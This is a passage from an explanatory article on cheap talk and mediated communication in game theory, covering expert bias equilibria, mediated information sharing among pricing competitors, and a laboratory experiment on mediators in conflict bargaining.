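2. If θ is below 0.2, the decision-maker picks 0.1.
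3. If it is above 0.2, the lottery ends the talk with probability 4/9, and the decision-maker picks 0.6.
4. Otherwise the expert adds whether θ is below or above 0.4, and the decision-maker picks 0.3 or 0.7.

An expert whose number is 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "below" leads to 0.1 and a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 or, with probability 4/9, to 0.6, so the expected loss is 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04. The risk that the talk will stop deters experts with lower numbers from exaggerating. The decision-maker's loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator for this bias, compared with about 0.031 for one message.

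Goltsman and colleagues prove that a conversation with a fixed maximum length can match the mediator only if the bias is at most 1/8 or above ½, where even a mediator is useless. With a bias of 0.2, matching the mediator requires that an expert whose number is 0 get a decision of exactly 0.2. The proof shows that the decision must then be 0.2 for all numbers from 0 to some limit and for no others, and the limit must be 0.4 for those numbers to average 0.2. But an expert whose number is just under 0.4 wants a decision of almost 0.6. By posing as someone with a higher number, this expert can guarantee a decision between 0.4 and 0.7, which is much closer to 0.6 than 0.2 is.

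Two rounds of talk can still close part of the gap. Krishna and Morgan also found equilibria in which a higher θ sometimes leads to a lower decision, and these exist for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. In one such equilibrium, with a bias of 0.2, the expert first says whether θ is between about 0.14 and 0.965. If it is, the decision-maker picks about 0.55. If not, a lottery lets the talk continue with probability 0.57. If the talk continues, the expert says whether θ is below or above that range, and the decision-maker picks 0.07 or 0.98 accordingly. If it stops, the decision-maker picks about 0.25. The expected loss is about 0.057, roughly halfway between the losses with one message and with a mediator.

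For biases between 1/8 and ½, Goltsman and colleagues could not determine the best conversation or rule out that talk with no maximum length does as well as a mediator. Above 1/√8, they knew of no conversation that conveys any information, although a mediator still helps up to ½. According to *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023), a mediator adds nothing to long talk between an expert and a decision-maker who has only two actions, but can help both of them when there are three.

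### Competitors who share information

In the expert's case, only one side has private information and only the other side acts. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, instead study firms that each have private information and set a price. They have in mind intermediaries such as RealPage, whose software used nonpublic data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The mediator in their model knows only what the firms report, and the firms can lie to it and ignore its recommendations.

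Suppose first that each firm privately knows its own costs. A firm with high costs charges more, and any firm charges more when it expects its rivals to do so. Useful recommendations would therefore lead firms that report high costs to expect higher prices from their rivals. But a firm with low costs gains most when its rivals charge more, because it earns a larger margin on each extra customer, so it would claim to have high costs. Dai and Merotto prove that, as a result, no mediator can give useful recommendations, whatever the distribution of costs. Talk among the firms can't help either, because by the revelation principle a mediator could reproduce anything that talk achieves.

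If firms privately know their demand instead, a mediator can sometimes help. Suppose two firms each sell d − ½ × their own price + ¼ × the other's price, and have a cost of 2 per unit. Each firm knows its own d, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9. A mediator can use the following plan:

1. Each firm privately tells the mediator whether its d is below about 1.48.
2. If both say yes, the mediator announces this. Otherwise the mediator announces that at least one firm didn't.
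3. Each firm sets its best price given what it has learned.

After the announcement that both firms have low demand, each expects the other to charge about 3. After the other announcement, a low-demand firm expects its rival to charge about 8.2. A firm that reports high demand always hears this other announcement, so it learns nothing. A firm that reports low demand makes its rival charge slightly less on average, but it learns when the rival's price will be low and can adjust its own. For a firm with very low demand, this information is worth more than the higher rival price it could get by lying. In Dai and Merotto's general plan, the mediator only sometimes announces that all firms have low demand.

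The plan works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. For two firms, let r be the effect of the other's price on a firm's sales, C the unit cost and μ the average of d. As long as prices don't fall below cost, the gap between μ and the lowest d must be greater than

(2μ − (1 − 2r)C)/(3 − 2r).

Here the gap is 4 and the required gap is 3.6. If every firm's demand rises by 1, the gap stays at 4 but the required gap rises to 4.4, so no mediator can get the firms to share anything. Higher demand raises margins, which tempts each firm more to push up its rival's price.

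Public talk conveys nothing in the example, even with the lower demand. If the firms announce their demand publicly and simultaneously, each firm makes whatever announcement raises its rival's price the most. What a firm hears from its rival doesn't depend on what it says, so there is no way to reward it for admitting low demand. The mediator, however, can make what a firm learns depend on what it reported.

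Dai and Merotto's comparison covers only one round of simultaneous public messages. With private channels, four or more players can use protocols that reproduce any mediated plan in a game with finitely many types and actions. The theorems behind those protocols don't apply directly here, because demand and prices vary continuously. But the mediator's plan needs only a yes or no from each firm and one of two announcements. Four firms could compute the announcement from secret shares without learning anything else, so with private lines they could probably share information even where public talk fails. Two firms can't use this method, because both know every message.

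### Mediators in the laboratory

These comparisons assume that people play the best equilibrium. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested this assumption at Columbia University, using a model from *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). In that model, a mediator who receives confidential reports can prevent conflicts that simple direct talk can't.

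Two subjects divided 100 points. Each was privately strong or weak. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. Two subjects of equal strength then got 35 each, and a strong subject facing a weak one got all 70. There were 12 sessions with 12 subjects each. In half of the sessions each subject was strong with probability ½, and in the other half with probability 1/3. Every session included 20 rounds of direct talk, 20 with a computer mediator and 30 with a human mediator, which worked as follows:

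- **Direct talk.** The two subjects sent each other one message, "strong", "weak" or silence. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out.
- **Computer mediator.** They sent the message to a computer, which recommended a division or refused to mediate, following a plan that everyone could see on a screen. Each subject could accept or reject the recommendation.
- **Human mediator.** A third subject played the mediator and could choose freely between recommending 50–50, recommending 70–30 in favour of either side, and refusing to mediate. Each subject was the mediator in 10 of the 30 rounds.

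When each side was strong with probability ½, the computer recommended a 50–50 split after two reports of "weak". After one "strong" and one "weak", it recommended 70–30 in favour of the strong side with probability 5/8, and 50–50 otherwise. After two reports of "strong", it recommended 50–50 half the time and refused to mediate the other half. If both sides report honestly and accept the recommendations, peace follows 87.5% of the time. When each side is strong with probability 1/3, the best plan is different and gives peace 77.8% of the time.

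| | Strong with probability ½ | Strong with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak subjects who said "weak": direct talk | 31% | 30% |
| Weak subjects who said "weak": human mediator | 38% | 49% |
| Weak subjects who said "weak": computer mediator | 57% | 64% |
| Peace: direct talk | 57% | 49% |
| Peace: human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Peace: computer mediator | 55% | 46% |

Weak subjects were about twice as honest with the computer as with each other, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than with direct talk, and it was less frequent with human mediators.

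Part of the explanation is that the plan leaves people almost indifferent between following it and deviating. When each subject is strong with probability ½, a weak subject who expects everyone else to be honest and obedient gets 43.75 points on average whether they tell the truth or claim to be strong. A strong subject who receives a 50–50 recommendation faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7, so fighting gives 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 points on average, the same as accepting. If one weak subject in ten lies, fighting gives about 50.3, and every such strong subject should refuse. In the experiment, strong subjects who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 recommendations. Some strong subjects accepted when in theory they should have refused, so there was more peace than in the equilibria with a similar amount of lying.

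When strength had probability 1/3, the plan didn't hide the opponent's report, but peace still fell well short of 77.8%. Weak subjects who lied made the computer refuse more often. Some strong subjects claimed to be weak and then rejected the computer's offer, which they could do without losing anything. Casella and colleagues also show that each plan has many equilibria, in which the frequency of peace ranges from zero to the predicted maximum, so people can't tell from the announcement of a good plan which equilibrium to play.

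The experiment compares mediators with conversations of one message each. It doesn't test the protocols that replace a mediator, but it suggests that a protocol that reproduced the computer's plan perfectly would bring no more peace than the computer did. Casella and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim, a mediator who garbled an informed player's messages made that player more truthful and moderately raised payoffs. Only one player had private information in that experiment, unlike in the conflict game.
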